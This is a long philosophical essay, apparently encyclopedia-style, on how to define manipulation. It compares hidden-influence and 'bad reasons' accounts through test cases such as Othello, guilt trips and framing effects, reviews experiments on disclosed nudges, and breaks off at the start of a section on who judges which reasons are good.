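# What makes influence manipulative: neutral and condemning definitions, and whether the line depends on social norms

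## What is being asked when influence is called manipulation

Manipulation is a way of influencing what other people believe, feel or do, and the word usually implies criticism. Philosophers disagree about which kinds of influence count as manipulation and whether manipulation is always wrong. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), starts with an example. Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. He has given her his reasons without persuading her, and he is unwilling to use force. He could still charm her until she wants to please him, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty for preferring her own, nag her, or let her know that he will sulk if she goes ahead.

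Noggle lists ten such tactics. Several have everyday names, such as "gaslighting" (Irving makes Tonya doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his) and "emotional blackmail" (Irving threatens to sulk or withdraw his friendship). Noggle thinks one could reasonably call each of them manipulation, though he does not expect everyone to agree about every item. Whether some of them count depends on details the story leaves out. For instance, if Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, perhaps Irving does not manipulate her when he makes her feel guilty about it.

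The list is hard to theorize about because its items resemble one another so little. Exaggeration tends to fail once Tonya sees through it, while nagging is done openly. Charm is pleasant to receive, unlike a threatened sulk. Either these tactics share something that is easy to miss, or the word "manipulation" has several meanings.

Some uses of the word have nothing to do with Tonya. A doctor manipulates a broken bone and a pilot manipulates the controls of a plane, and nobody objects. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, traces this older sense to the Latin for "hand" and dates the first recorded English use of the psychological sense to 1828. In debates about free will, the word refers to something far more drastic, the total reprogramming of a person's mind, which raises separate questions.

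### Between persuasion and coercion

Irving's tactics fall between two other kinds of influence, which Todd (2013) illustrates in *Manipulation*. Cody tells Valerie to hand over her money or her life. Rick, a charity worker, asks her for a donation and points out her moral reasons to help people in need. Both men want Valerie's money, but neither manipulates her. Rick uses rational persuasion, which offers reasons and evidence that the target (the person being influenced) can assess. Cody uses coercion, which is influence by force, or by threats that leave no reasonable alternative. The definition specifies "reasonable" because people under coercion nearly always have some alternative. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, notes that someone who faces a legal penalty can still pay the fine, go to jail or try to flee.

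Irving has given up on Rick's method and refuses to use Cody's. Manipulation could be defined as all influence that falls between the two. Bioethicists long used roughly this definition, which they took from a 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. It is simple and covers all ten of Irving's tactics.

This scheme also covers a great deal else. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, points out that it makes a professor manipulative when she offers her students extra credit for attending a lecture, and a man manipulative when he flatters his wife to cheer her up after a bad day. Hardly anyone would use the word for either. Cohen adds the smile you give a clerk when you reach the desk and the friendly pat on a colleague's shoulder at a difficult moment. He also argues more generally from how language works. The sentence "Go on, do as you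 said!" can be a command, a plea or a sneer, and the listener learns which from tone, expression and setting, none of which is an argument she could check. If influence of that sort counts as manipulation, then all talk is manipulation, and the word can no longer be used to tell one kind of influence from another.

Defining manipulation as "neither persuasion nor coercion" has a second defect, which would remain even without the counterexamples. Because the definition only says what manipulation is not, it is only as clear as the concepts of persuasion and coercion. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, doubt that philosophers understand either of these types of influence well enough for this purpose. Cohen's example of a blurred border supports their doubt. Someone tells a partner, "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" Depending on the couple and the moment,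 the same words may be a fair reminder of the consequences of refusing, a piece of manipulative pressure, or a plain threat.

Blumenthal-Barby proposes dropping the label. She renames much of the middle ground "nonargumentative influence" and wants bioethicists to classify an influence first, then ask separately whether it is permissible. This may well be the better procedure for health policy. But people will still accuse each other of manipulation, and we would still need to work out what they mean.

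### Two questions, and how they constrain each other

Noggle separates two questions that a theory of manipulation might answer. The identification question is which influence counts as manipulation, and the evaluation question is when manipulation is wrong, and why. Both questions also arise outside philosophy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

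The questions are distinct, but an answer to one limits the possible answers to the other. If manipulation is everything between persuasion and coercion, as on the broad definition, and is also always wrong, then the professor who offers extra credit acts wrongly, and so does anyone who smiles at a clerk. The only permissible non-coercive way to influence people would be to persuade them by argument. Few people would accept that, as Noggle says, so at least one of the two claims has to be rejected.

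Faden, Beauchamp and King kept the definition but judged manipulation less harshly. According to Blumenthal-Barby, they thought that some manipulative influences leave the target's action autonomous, meaning that the action is still the target's own. But if smiles and incentives are manipulation too, we can know that Irving manipulated Tonya and still know very little about whether she has a complaint. The alternative is to narrow the definition and keep the strong verdict, which requires explaining what the narrower class of influences has in common.

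A definition of manipulation can also suggest what makes it wrong. If manipulation is closely related to lying, it makes sense to look first at the reasons against lying. If it is closer to mild coercion, it makes sense to start with the reasons against coercion. Some philosophers suspect that manipulation has no common core. Jongepier and Klenk observe that without a feature shared by every case, no single moral reason can count against every case. Sulking to get one's way and comforting a friend might then both count as manipulation but have nothing morally in common.

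Answers to the evaluation question differ in strength, and two terms help to distinguish them. An act is pro tanto wrong if something counts morally against it, though other considerations may outweigh that objection. For example, most people would say that someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend in order to drive an injured stranger to hospital does the right thing but still owes the friend an apology. An act is presumptively wrong if it is wrong unless the circumstances outweigh or cancel the objection. The two terms differ because circumstances can cancel a presumptive objection entirely, leaving nothing to apologize for.

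### Homicide and murder

Some definitions of manipulation try to answer two questions at once, whether an act is manipulative and whether it is wrong, by making wrongness part of the word's meaning. The philosopher Allen Wood gives the example of "murder" defined as "wrongful homicide". Under that definition, it makes no sense to ask whether a particular murder was wrongful, only whether a particular killing was murder. "Homicide", by contrast, means the killing of one human being by another, so a woman who kills an attacker in self-defense has committed homicide whether or not she did anything wrong.

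A neutral definition makes "manipulation" a word like "homicide", which leaves open whether the act was wrong. A condemning definition, which philosophers call "moralized", makes it a word like "murder", so influence must be wrongful to count as manipulation. Philosophers also speak of "thick" concepts, which both describe and evaluate. Sunstein's examples are "generous", "brave", "kind" and "cruel". He prefers to define manipulation first and judge it afterwards, as do Wood and Cohen.

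Under a neutral definition, every case of manipulation might still turn out to be wrong, but this would be a discovery about manipulation rather than part of what the word means. Under a condemning definition, we still need a moral argument, but we need it earlier. Before we could say that Irving manipulated Tonya by making her feel guilty, we would have to establish that he wronged her. Some definitions look condemning but are neutral. "Influence by deception", for example, does not mention wrongness, but it picks out a feature that most people already have reason to object to, which would explain why "manipulation" sounds like a reproach.

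The choice between a neutral and a condemning definition affects what counts as evidence. Todd discusses a man, Jones, who wears cologne on a date in the hope that his date will simply feel attracted to him, without reflecting on why she should. Many people would hesitate to call this manipulation. Todd assumes that a good account should exclude influence that we rightly regard as morally unproblematic. On that assumption, any definition that counts Jones's use of cologne as manipulation is wrong, because what he does is innocent. Someone with a neutral definition can accept that some manipulation is harmless, just as some homicide is justified. The only objection they need to worry about is that competent speakers would not call it manipulation. A good part of the literature consists of counterexamples, and for many of them it is worth checking whether the objection is about morality or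 about how people use the word.

### Two things that philosophers call norms

The word "norms" is also ambiguous. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, proposed that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain "norms or ideals", by which he meant standards of reasoning. For example, a belief should be true, and a person should attend to it only if it is relevant to the matter at hand. A desire should agree with what the person thinks she has most reason to do. An emotion should fit the facts and draw attention to what is important in the situation.

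A social norm is a rule that members of a group follow because they expect others to follow it and to want it followed. Todd appeals to social norms in one of his two tentative explanations of why the cologne seems innocent. He suggests that people who agree to go on a date know the accepted "rules" of dating, which allow some effort to be attractive.

We can tell the two apart by imagining that everyone's expectations change. If a jealous husband believes that his faithful wife is having an affair, his belief is false whatever the people around him expect of husbands, wives or gossips. In the cologne case, however, Todd's second explanation would no longer excuse Jones if people never wore scent on a date and thought it underhand.

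Writers in this literature call both kinds "norms". Jongepier and Klenk group together, as "norm views", theories that appeal to norms of belief, practical norms or moral norms, and they mention social expectations as one way of describing what a norm is. Because the word covers both kinds, the claim that manipulation violates norms does not imply that what counts as manipulation depends on the local culture. Social norms may still help to draw the line, but that needs a separate argument.

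In practice, standards of reasoning can be hard to separate from social norms, as one of Noggle's cases shows. Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks so that she will give his wish for Chinese food more weight than she should. This looks like a failure of relevance, which is a standard of reasoning. But his wish should count for less tonight only because they agreed to take turns. Noggle also admits that there are no settled criteria for when an emotion is appropriate, and that reasonable people often disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance.

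### Six test cases

Theories of manipulation stand or fall largely by what they imply about particular examples. Six are especially useful, because they pull in different directions.

- In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago leads Othello to believe that his wife Desdemona is unfaithful. He works largely by insinuation, helped by a handkerchief of hers that turns up in another man's possession, and Othello, in a jealous rage, kills her.
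- A father presses his adult child to visit him in a remote part of California. He brings up the years he spent raising the child, which were not always fun, and adds that he may not live much longer. Sunstein offers this plea as a case to classify, and it is a fair specimen of the guilt trip, a tactic that can work even on someone who sees exactly what is going on.
- A teenager nags a parent for a new phone, day after day. The teenager hides nothing, neither the aim nor the method.
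- A job applicant dresses up for an interview. One good suit is poor evidence of what its wearer is like on an ordinary working day, and yet interviewers expect it, and turning up in whatever came to hand might even seem rude.
- A government requires frightening pictures of diseased smokers on cigarette packets. The danger is real. The pictures may tell smokers nothing that they did not already know, and they work at least partly through fear.
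- Tonya is now a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is the FBI interrogator who has to find it before it explodes. He tricks her into giving away the location.

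## Manipulation as hidden influence

Iago's plan works only as long as Othello does not see through it. Perhaps all manipulation works this way, by steering people without their noticing. Alan Ware (1981) developed an early version of this view in *The Concept of Manipulation*, as part of democratic theory. According to Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Ware held that the target of manipulation does not know or understand how someone is influencing her. Alan Strudler (2005) claimed only that it is sufficient for manipulation to change a person's behavior through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain", which left room for other kinds of manipulation.

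The most influential version comes from *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which states that "manipulation is hidden influence". More fully, manipulating people means "intentionally and covertly influencing their decision-making" by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities as decision-makers. Influence is covert when it works in "a way they aren't consciously aware of" and "couldn't easily become aware of" if they tried to understand what was affecting their decision. A shopper who walks past a large sign without reading it is not a victim of hidden influence, because the shopper could easily have noticed the sign.

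This gives manipulation a distinguishing feature, which the definition "neither persuasion nor coercion" did not. Cody the robber needs Valerie to notice his threat, and Rick the charity worker needs her to follow his argument, but a manipulator needs her not to notice his influence. The view also explains why people who discover they have been manipulated feel "played", as Susser and colleagues put it, because they acted for reasons they could not recognize at the time. Lying is one of several kinds of manipulation on this view. Someone who wants his partner to clean the house can falsely say that his mother is coming to visit, but he could also work on his partner's desires or emotions without creating any false belief. The definition is neutral, since Susser and colleagues allow that a greater benefit can justify the harm of manipulation.

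### Three things a manipulator can hide

A target may not notice that anyone is influencing her, may notice but not understand how the influence works on her, or may understand both but be wrong about what the influencer wants. Ware and Strudler focused mainly on how the influence works, but Bělohrad (2019) argues in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. This helps him answer an objection that Cohen describes. Some manipulative communication makes no statement, so it is neither true nor false, and it is hard to see how it could deceive anyone. On Bělohrad's approach, a sigh can still deceive people about why someone is sighing.

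The six test cases come out differently depending on what has to be hidden.

| Case | Unaware of the influence? | Unaware of how it works? | Unaware of the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iago and Othello | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| The father's guilt trip | No | No | No |
| The nagging teenager | No | No | No |
| The applicant's suit | No | Perhaps | No |
| Pictures on cigarette packets | No | Perhaps | No |
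| The FBI interrogator's trick | Yes | Yes | Only of the aim of the trick |

The interrogator case complicates Bělohrad's account. The terrorist knows that Irving wants the location of the bomb, but he doesn't see the purpose of one particular remark. So anyone who defines manipulation by hidden aims must mean the aim of the individual move.

The suit and the cigarette packets pose a problem for the middle column. Interviewers know why applicants dress up and smokers know why the pictures are there, but they may not know how strongly the suit or the pictures affect them. If that ignorance were enough to make influence manipulative, most influence would be manipulation, because few people can say how a tone of voice affects them.

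### Manipulation in plain sight

The father and the teenager get "no" in every column, but guilt trips and nagging are standard examples of manipulation. So is peer pressure, even though teenagers who press a friend to smoke don't hide what they want. Klenk collects more cases in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*. In one, from Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father Mike thinks the city is too dangerous and keeps telling her that he and her mother will be "sick with fear" if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels. In another, from Moti Gorin, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, without hiding what he hopes for. She relapses, and he gets the promotion.

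These cases may work through feelings whose effect the target overlooks, but feelings matter less in an example Klenk takes from Krstić and Saville. Japanese propagandists in the Second World War promised good treatment to Black American soldiers who defected. The soldiers knew that the promise was false and a trick. But their white comrades could not be sure that they knew, so trust broke down and the army withdrew the Black units. What the Black soldiers knew was hidden from their white comrades, but the propagandists were not the ones hiding it.

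Susser and colleagues anticipated cases of open temptation and open guilt trips. They suspect that the influencer in such cases has usually tried to hide the strategy and failed. They count this as attempted manipulation, which they think succeeds only if the target stays unaware. This is plausible for Mike, who might well prefer that Janice not think too hard about what he is doing. It does not fit the teenager, who never tries to hide anything. Nagging cannot work unnoticed, because a parent who does not notice it has no reason to buy a phone to make it stop.

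Klenk also objects to making manipulation depend on successful concealment. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride by asking her to imagine what her colleagues will think of the car, and she notices what he is doing. On the hidden influence view he has not manipulated her, although he did the same thing he would have done to a less alert customer. Klenk thinks the influencer's conduct should determine whether the influence is manipulative. He also worries that the view shifts the burden onto targets, who would then have a duty to see through people trying to influence them.

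This objection seems weaker than the counterexamples. Many verbs depend on success in the same way. Nobody has persuaded a listener who remains unconvinced, however good the argument was. Susser and colleagues can say that the salesman acted manipulatively but failed to manipulate. They have more trouble with influence that works even though the target sees through it. Klenk imagines Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, who is shown more and more baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is seeing them, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

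Another way to defend the view is to require less concealment. Whitfield (2020), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, requires only that the manipulator's methods "obscure and render deniable" his intentions. This suits political cases such as one of Whitfield's opening examples, a lobbying organization whose mailings closely resemble utility bills. It also helps with guilt trips, since the father in California can say that he was only telling his child how he felt, and Mike can say that he and his wife really will be worried.

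But the teenager has nothing to deny and would gain nothing by denying it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle doubts that people must be able to plausibly deny their intentions for nagging and peer pressure to work, or to count as manipulation. Even a guilt trip can continue after someone admits to it, as when the father says, "Yes, I'm trying to make you feel guilty, and so you should."

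A defender of the hidden-influence view could reply that nagging is really pressure, and that people who call it manipulation use the word loosely. This reply is consistent, but it excludes much of what people complain about when they say someone manipulated them. Klenk instead defines manipulation by the influencer's carelessness about reasons, which lets him include cases of open influence.

### Harmless influence and the surgeon's choice of words

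The view also seems to count too much as manipulation. Klenk mentions a nurse who assists at your operation and whose influence you don't notice. That case is easy to set aside because the nurse isn't trying to hide anything. A harder case is a host who turns the music down toward midnight so that his guests will start to think about going home. It works, and most of the guests don't notice, but few of them would feel manipulated if they found out.

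Susser and colleagues could answer that the host does not exploit any weakness in how his guests make decisions. They rely on this condition elsewhere. They do not think nutrition labels manipulate anyone, because the labels are in the open and help people decide. They do find it plausible that a cafeteria manipulates customers by putting healthier food at eye level, which takes advantage of a bias customers are unaware of. But the host's influence is also hidden. If the cafeteria manipulates people and the host does not, the difference must be the exploited weakness, so hiddenness alone does not distinguish manipulation from harmless influence.

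The way a doctor words a risk may also influence a patient's decision. According to Noggle, some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate. Psychologists call this a framing effect. A surgeon who says "90% survival" because she wants the patient to agree is not lying, since both figures state the same fact. The patient hears every word but does not notice that the wording affected his decision.

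Some people defend the surgeon by pointing out that she has to say something, and that even if she gives both figures, one must come first. Noggle replies that passengers in a crowded subway car are bound to bump into one another, but this does not entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out through the closing doors. An effect that is unavoidable in general can still be wrong to use deliberately. On the hidden influence view, then, two surgeons might use the same words with the same effect, and only the one who chose them to influence the patient would be manipulating him. This seems right, although it makes manipulation very hard to detect from outside.

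The surgeon could also give both figures and explain that people respond to the wording. If the frame works because it is hidden, doing so should weaken its effect. Researchers have tested that idea, but mostly on a different kind of influence.

### What happens when people know about the nudge

That influence is the default, an option that takes effect unless the person changes it. Defaults are one kind of nudge. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use that term for a subtle, non-coercive change in how a choice is presented, meant to help people choose better. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that such techniques "typically work best in the dark".

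Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You are about to be nudged*, tested this with hypothetical advance directives, forms on which people state what care they would want if they were near death and too ill to say. The participants were Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers with an average age of about 50. The paper gives their number as both 758 and 1,027. Each participant was randomly given a form whose prechecked answers favored either prolonging life or relieving suffering. Some learned about these defaults before they filled in the form, and the others only afterward. Everyone then chose again on a form with nothing checked.

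The form asked about five specific treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes. On average across the five, 46.9% of unwarned participants chose comfort when it was the default, against 30.2% when prolonging life was the default, a gap of about 17 percentage points. With a warning, the figures were 50.7% and 41.2%, a gap of about 10 points. Among those who learned of the default only after the first form, the gap was still 11 points when they chose again on the blank form. The default had no effect on the overall goal of care, where more than three quarters of every group preferred comfort. Defaults may have more effect on people who are actually ill. Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, gave advance directives to 132 seriously ill patients and found that the default influenced their overall goals.

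Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that policymakers can disclose nudges "with little diminution" in their impact. That is generous, since at face value the warning removed about two fifths of the effect. The warning was also limited. Participants learned that some forms favored comfort and others favored longer life, and how to change an answer, but not that the influence works because people tend to stay with whatever is checked. They did know that other people had the opposite default, which gave them little reason to take their own as advice, yet their default still affected them.

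Most later experiments have found that disclosing a nudge does not reduce its effect. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviews tests on charitable giving, unpaid extra work, food choices and the sharing of personal data, and finds only a few exceptions. In one, by Gråd and colleagues, the share of participants who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50% when the nudge was disclosed.

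In *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) pooled 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behavior slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). This difference is not robust. Two corrections for publication bias reduced it to about zero, while a third raised it to 0.40, and it was absent in the studies that included a group with no nudge. These results don't establish that disclosure makes nudges stronger, but they also don't suggest that it generally makes them much weaker.

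The evidence is narrower than the number of studies suggests. Defaults account for 88% of the effects that Bruns and colleagues pooled, and only two of the studies took place in the field. Some disclosures were close to requests. One told participants that going along with the nudge would guarantee that the researchers met their objectives. Telling people about a nudge also doesn't always make them aware of it. Michaelsen notes several studies in which only about half of the participants, or fewer, could answer simple multiple-choice comprehension questions. In one experiment, 71% of students noticed a default that nobody had pointed out to them. If the "told" and "untold" groups knew much the same things, we would expect them to behave alike.

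Even so, the results raise problems for parts of the hidden influence view. Strudler's condition is that an influence works *only* because people are unaware of it. An undisclosed default does not meet this condition if defaults do not get most of their power from concealment. Susser and colleagues can still call it manipulation, since they ask whether an influence is hidden, not why it works. But they also hold that once people know about an influence, this knowledge becomes a regular part of how they decide. The participants who chose again on a blank form had that knowledge, and their answers still reflected the default. The first form may have changed how they thought about the question, or they may have wanted to be consistent or could not be bothered to think again. If they could not be bothered, knowing about the influence did not give them much control over it.

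None of this settles the surgeon's case, because Michaelsen's review describes no test of survival and fatality wording, and a checked box is much easier to spot than the effect of a phrase.

### Would it survive disclosure?

The idea behind these experiments suggests an everyday test for manipulation, which is to ask whether the influence would still work if the influencer disclosed it. Iago's and the interrogator's influence would not, so the test rightly counts it as manipulative. But the test misses nagging and the campaign against the recovering alcoholic, which would still work if disclosed. It also counts a surprise party as manipulative, because nobody can surprise a guest who knows about it, though this is not what people have in mind when they complain of manipulation.

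One could instead ask whether the target would accept the influence after learning about it. This version gives a better answer about the surprise party, and it counts nagging as manipulative, since parents resent it. But people also resent honest criticism and parking fines, which aren't manipulative. Whether people accept an influence can also depend on when they learn about it. In some of the studies Michaelsen reviews, participants thought worse of whoever had set up a default if they learned about it afterward, while other studies found no such effect when participants were told beforehand. People may object partly to not having been told.

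Neither version works as a definition, but both can give grounds for suspecting manipulation. If an influence would stop working once disclosed, the person using it should be able to explain why it needs secrecy. The host of a surprise party can easily explain this. A surgeon may find it harder to tell a patient, "I told you the survival rate was 90% because you might have refused if I had said that 10% of patients die."

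All of this assumes that we can tell when an influence is hidden, which is not always clear. Suppose the patient is a statistician who automatically turns every survival rate into a death rate. The influence of the surgeon's wording is probably not hidden from her. Susser and colleagues speak of what people "couldn't easily" become aware of, but how easy that is varies from person to person. If we judge by what each target actually works out, much of the influence on an unusually naive person will count as hidden, whereas almost none will if the standard is what an expert in psychology could work out.

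Michaelsen notes that several ethicists have therefore chosen a standard in between, and ask whether a sufficiently attentive and knowledgeable observer could identify the nudge. A House of Lords committee took a similar position in 2011. It thought direct disclosure would be ethically better, but that it was enough if a perceptive person could recognise the nudge.

How much such an observer should know depends on the target and the situation. We can expect an experienced interviewer to know that applicants dress up and to allow for it, partly because everyone expects them to. But a frightened patient hearing about an operation for the first time can't be expected to know that he might have refused it if the surgeon had mentioned the deaths instead.

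## Manipulation as leading someone into bad reasons

A parent who gives in to nagging knows what is happening. So manipulation may depend less on what the target notices than on how the influence affects her thinking. People often say that manipulation "bypasses" reason, meaning that the influencer gets what he wants without engaging the target's own judgment about what to do. This would explain why manipulation seems so different from rational persuasion, but it is hard to say what counts as bypassing.

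### The trouble with "bypassing"

On a strict reading, an influence bypasses reason only if the target's deliberation plays no part in what she does. Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a message too brief to notice tells an audience to drink Coke, and they do. (Real subliminal advertising is almost certainly far less effective.) Gorin gives a more everyday example in *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*. Someone who finds it funny when you tap your foot plays upbeat music because he knows it will make you do it.

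None of Irving's ten tactics comes close to this. Tonya considers the guilt, the exaggerations or the threatened sulk, and then decides. Iago's plot even depends on Othello's ability to reason, because Othello has to draw a conclusion from the handkerchief. Gorin also describes a medical researcher who needs terminally ill volunteers for a drug trial. The new drug has worse side effects than the standard one, but the researcher truthfully tells patients that it extends life for twice as long, without mentioning that this means two months instead of one. His plan works only because the patients can recognize a longer life as a reason to enroll.

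We could instead define manipulation as any influence that brings something non-rational into a person's deliberation. The philosopher Joseph Raz expressed a similar idea when he wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Under this definition, Irving's tactics count as manipulation, but so do the frightening pictures on cigarette packets and the applicant's suit, since neither works by evidence alone. So do many appeals to the Golden Rule, which ask someone to imagine how it would feel to be treated the same way.

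A neutral definition would let us call the suit harmless manipulation. But we would still want to know what separates harmless manipulation from harmful manipulation, and both would bypass reason. Another response is to count some emotions as rational, since fear of lung cancer is hardly a failure of reason. But then some appeals to emotion are rational persuasion and others are manipulation, and we need a way to tell them apart, which is more or less what we hoped the idea of bypassing reason would give us.

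### Pushing someone away from a standard

Noggle avoids this dilemma by looking at the direction in which an influence pushes someone. In his 1996 definition, a manipulator tries to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from the standards of reasoning that apply to them. Few people have ideal beliefs or feelings to begin with, so the test is whether the manipulator tries to make them fall further short. Noggle compares all three to levers that a manipulator can move to the wrong setting.

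The simplest way to manipulate someone's beliefs is to lie. A swindler says he is a police officer trying to catch a dishonest bank teller, asks a woman to withdraw her savings, and disappears with them. Manipulators can also leave out a relevant fact. A charity may collect for a good cause without mentioning that most of the money goes to overhead, including large salaries. Donors then believe nothing false about the cause, but they decide without knowing where most of their money goes. The omission violates Noggle's standard of relevance, as red herrings do.

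For desires, he tells a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Skinner's students supposedly paid attention only when he stepped toward the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. If this was conditioning, Skinner came to want to move without ever believing that he had a reason to. Temptation also counts as manipulation, because it makes people most want to do something they think they have less reason to do than something else.

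An emotion can fail to fit the facts. For example, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul, which is a reason to be a little sad. Paul dislikes Mary and tries to make Peter angry with her instead. An emotion can also be reasonable but irrelevant to the decision at hand. Jill is anxious because her employer may lay people off. While she and Jack are discussing whose family to visit over the holidays, he reminds her of the possible layoffs, hoping that she will be too worried to argue.

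The same techniques are not manipulative when the influencer uses them to move someone *toward* a standard. Noggle calls this "counselling". In one of his examples, a person describes starving children in vivid detail so that a listener will give their suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves. This gives a sensible answer about the cigarette packets. A government that frightens smokers a bit more when they are less afraid than the danger warrants is not manipulating them, unless it deliberately terrifies them beyond what the danger warrants. The suit is less straightforward. An applicant who dresses up to avoid seeming rude is not being manipulative, but one who hopes the interviewer will read more into a good jacket than it shows is acting manipulatively, if only slightly.

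The philosopher Claudia Mills proposed something similar in a 1995 article on politics. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her, a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound", and knows that they are bad. This describes much political speech, but it seems too narrow for manipulation in general. Gorin imagines someone who leaves cigarettes where a recovering smoker will find them and does things to put him under stress, but offers him no reasons, good or bad.

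Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* raises a similar objection to Mills. A homeowner bakes cookies before an open house because the smell will make buyers more inclined to bid. Barnhill compares this with a bakery that puts fresh cookies in an open window. The smell and the purpose are the same, but only the homeowner seems to manipulate anyone. Barnhill thinks that Noggle's account explains the difference, because the smell of cookies is a good reason to buy a cookie but a poor reason to buy a house. The account also explains why a father manipulates his daughter when he makes her feel guilty about a vacation but not when he makes her feel guilty about embezzling from her employer.

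Still, Barnhill finds Noggle's account too broad. In one of her fictional cases, a political adviser tells President George W. Bush that decisions which look tough, such as invading Iraq, will get him re-elected. Bush is persuaded. He is far too self-interested and feels too little guilt, so he falls short of several ideals, with the adviser's encouragement. But Barnhill does not think the adviser manipulated him. She thinks it would have been manipulation to get the same result by flattering Bush's image of himself as a cowboy.

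Barnhill concludes that the target's self-interest matters to whether influence is manipulative. But manipulation does not always harm the target, as when a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine. In the published version, Barnhill therefore defines manipulation as directly influencing someone so that she "falls short of ideals for belief, desire, or emotion", either "in ways typically not in her self-interest" or in ways that probably do not serve it in the present context. The nurse's flirting qualifies because making medical decisions that way does not usually serve people's interests, even though it does here.

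Noggle's account may not need a clause about self-interest to handle the adviser's case. As far as the story goes, what the adviser said was true, and it gave Bush a real, though selfish, reason. Bush made a moral mistake in giving that reason so much weight, but the adviser did not trick him about what it was. If the relevant standards are standards of reasoning, and do not include every moral ideal that a person might fail to live up to, then Noggle's account already implies that the adviser did not manipulate Bush. But this requires separating standards of reasoning from moral ideals, which may not be possible for emotions such as guilt.

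All three definitions treat manipulation as trickery in a broad sense, and they fit cases of pressure less well. A parent who buys a child a phone to stop the nagging need not believe anything false or feel anything inappropriate. Noggle's 2025 version covers such cases by treating the surrender itself as a mistake, a failure of will. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, objects more generally that the leading rival to his own account defines manipulation as the violation of any of several distinct kinds of norm. A false belief and excessive guilt do look like different sorts of failure. Noggle would presumably answer that they are alike in the relevant respect, because in each case someone has tried to lead another person astray.

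### Influence that does not follow the reasons

Other philosophers refer directly to people's reasons for acting. Jason Hanna suggests that at least some manipulation is "the intentional use of nonrational means of influence" that make the target's deliberation worse. In his 2025 chapter *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein offers the broader idea of influence that fails to respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. This covers most cases, but people who disagree about what manipulation is will probably also disagree about what respecting that capacity requires.

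Gorin describes manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons". He explains tracking by contrasting manipulation with honest argument. If you are trying to persuade someone and realize halfway through that your argument is unsound, you will normally stop, even if she has not noticed the mistake, because you want her to be convinced for the right reasons. A manipulator would carry on, because he chose the argument only for its effect.

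It follows that someone can manipulate with good arguments. Suppose I plan to tell you an outrageous lie in two months and need you to trust me by then. In the meantime, I give you sensible advice, argue soundly, make true claims that you can easily check, and criticize other people when they lie. According to Gorin, I am manipulating you the whole time, and you would be right to say so if you later found the plan in my journal. This looks like a counterexample to Mills and Noggle, because every argument I give you improves your beliefs. Noggle replies that I am also using the good advice to try to convince you of something false, that I am trustworthy.

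The two accounts differ over the surgeon who says "90% survival" to get a patient's consent. Suppose she thinks the patient is more frightened of the operation than he should be, and picks the wording that will calm him to about the right degree. On Noggle's account she is counselling him, because what matters is the state of mind she means to produce. Gorin's account also considers how she produces it, and on that account she is still manipulating him, though paternalistically. She wants him to have the operation because he has good reason to have it, but she chose those words only because they work. Many patients would probably side with Gorin, since they resent being handled in this way even if they are glad they had the operation.

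Massimo Renzo (2025) comes closest to explaining that resentment. On his definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts "to adequately respond to their reasons for action", causing those people to fall short. They may fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason, like the patient who takes his heart medicine because a nurse has charmed him. Renzo thinks the manipulator needs the target's ability to decide and turns it against her, rather than bypassing it. This fits *Othello* well. Othello tries hard to find out whether his wife is faithful and to act on what he learns, and Iago uses these efforts to destroy him.

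Philosophers use the word "reasons" in several senses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks which of them a manipulator is supposed to interfere with. The word can refer to the reasons the facts give a person, whether or not she knows them, or to the reasons she thinks she has. Reasons can also be moral or self-interested, and the two can conflict. Suppose Tonya's plan is bound to fail, though neither she nor Irving knows it, and he scares her off it with an invented story. The facts give her good reason to drop the plan, but she drops it because of something false. Whether Irving interferes with her response to her reasons depends on which sense of the word we use, and on whether we judge by what he knew, what she thought or what was true.

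### The fanatic and the cynic

If a manipulator leads people away from good reasons or fitting emotions, who decides which reasons are good and which emotions fit? This question arises for every account in this family. Two cases, both adapted from remarks by Noggle, show how the possible answers differ.

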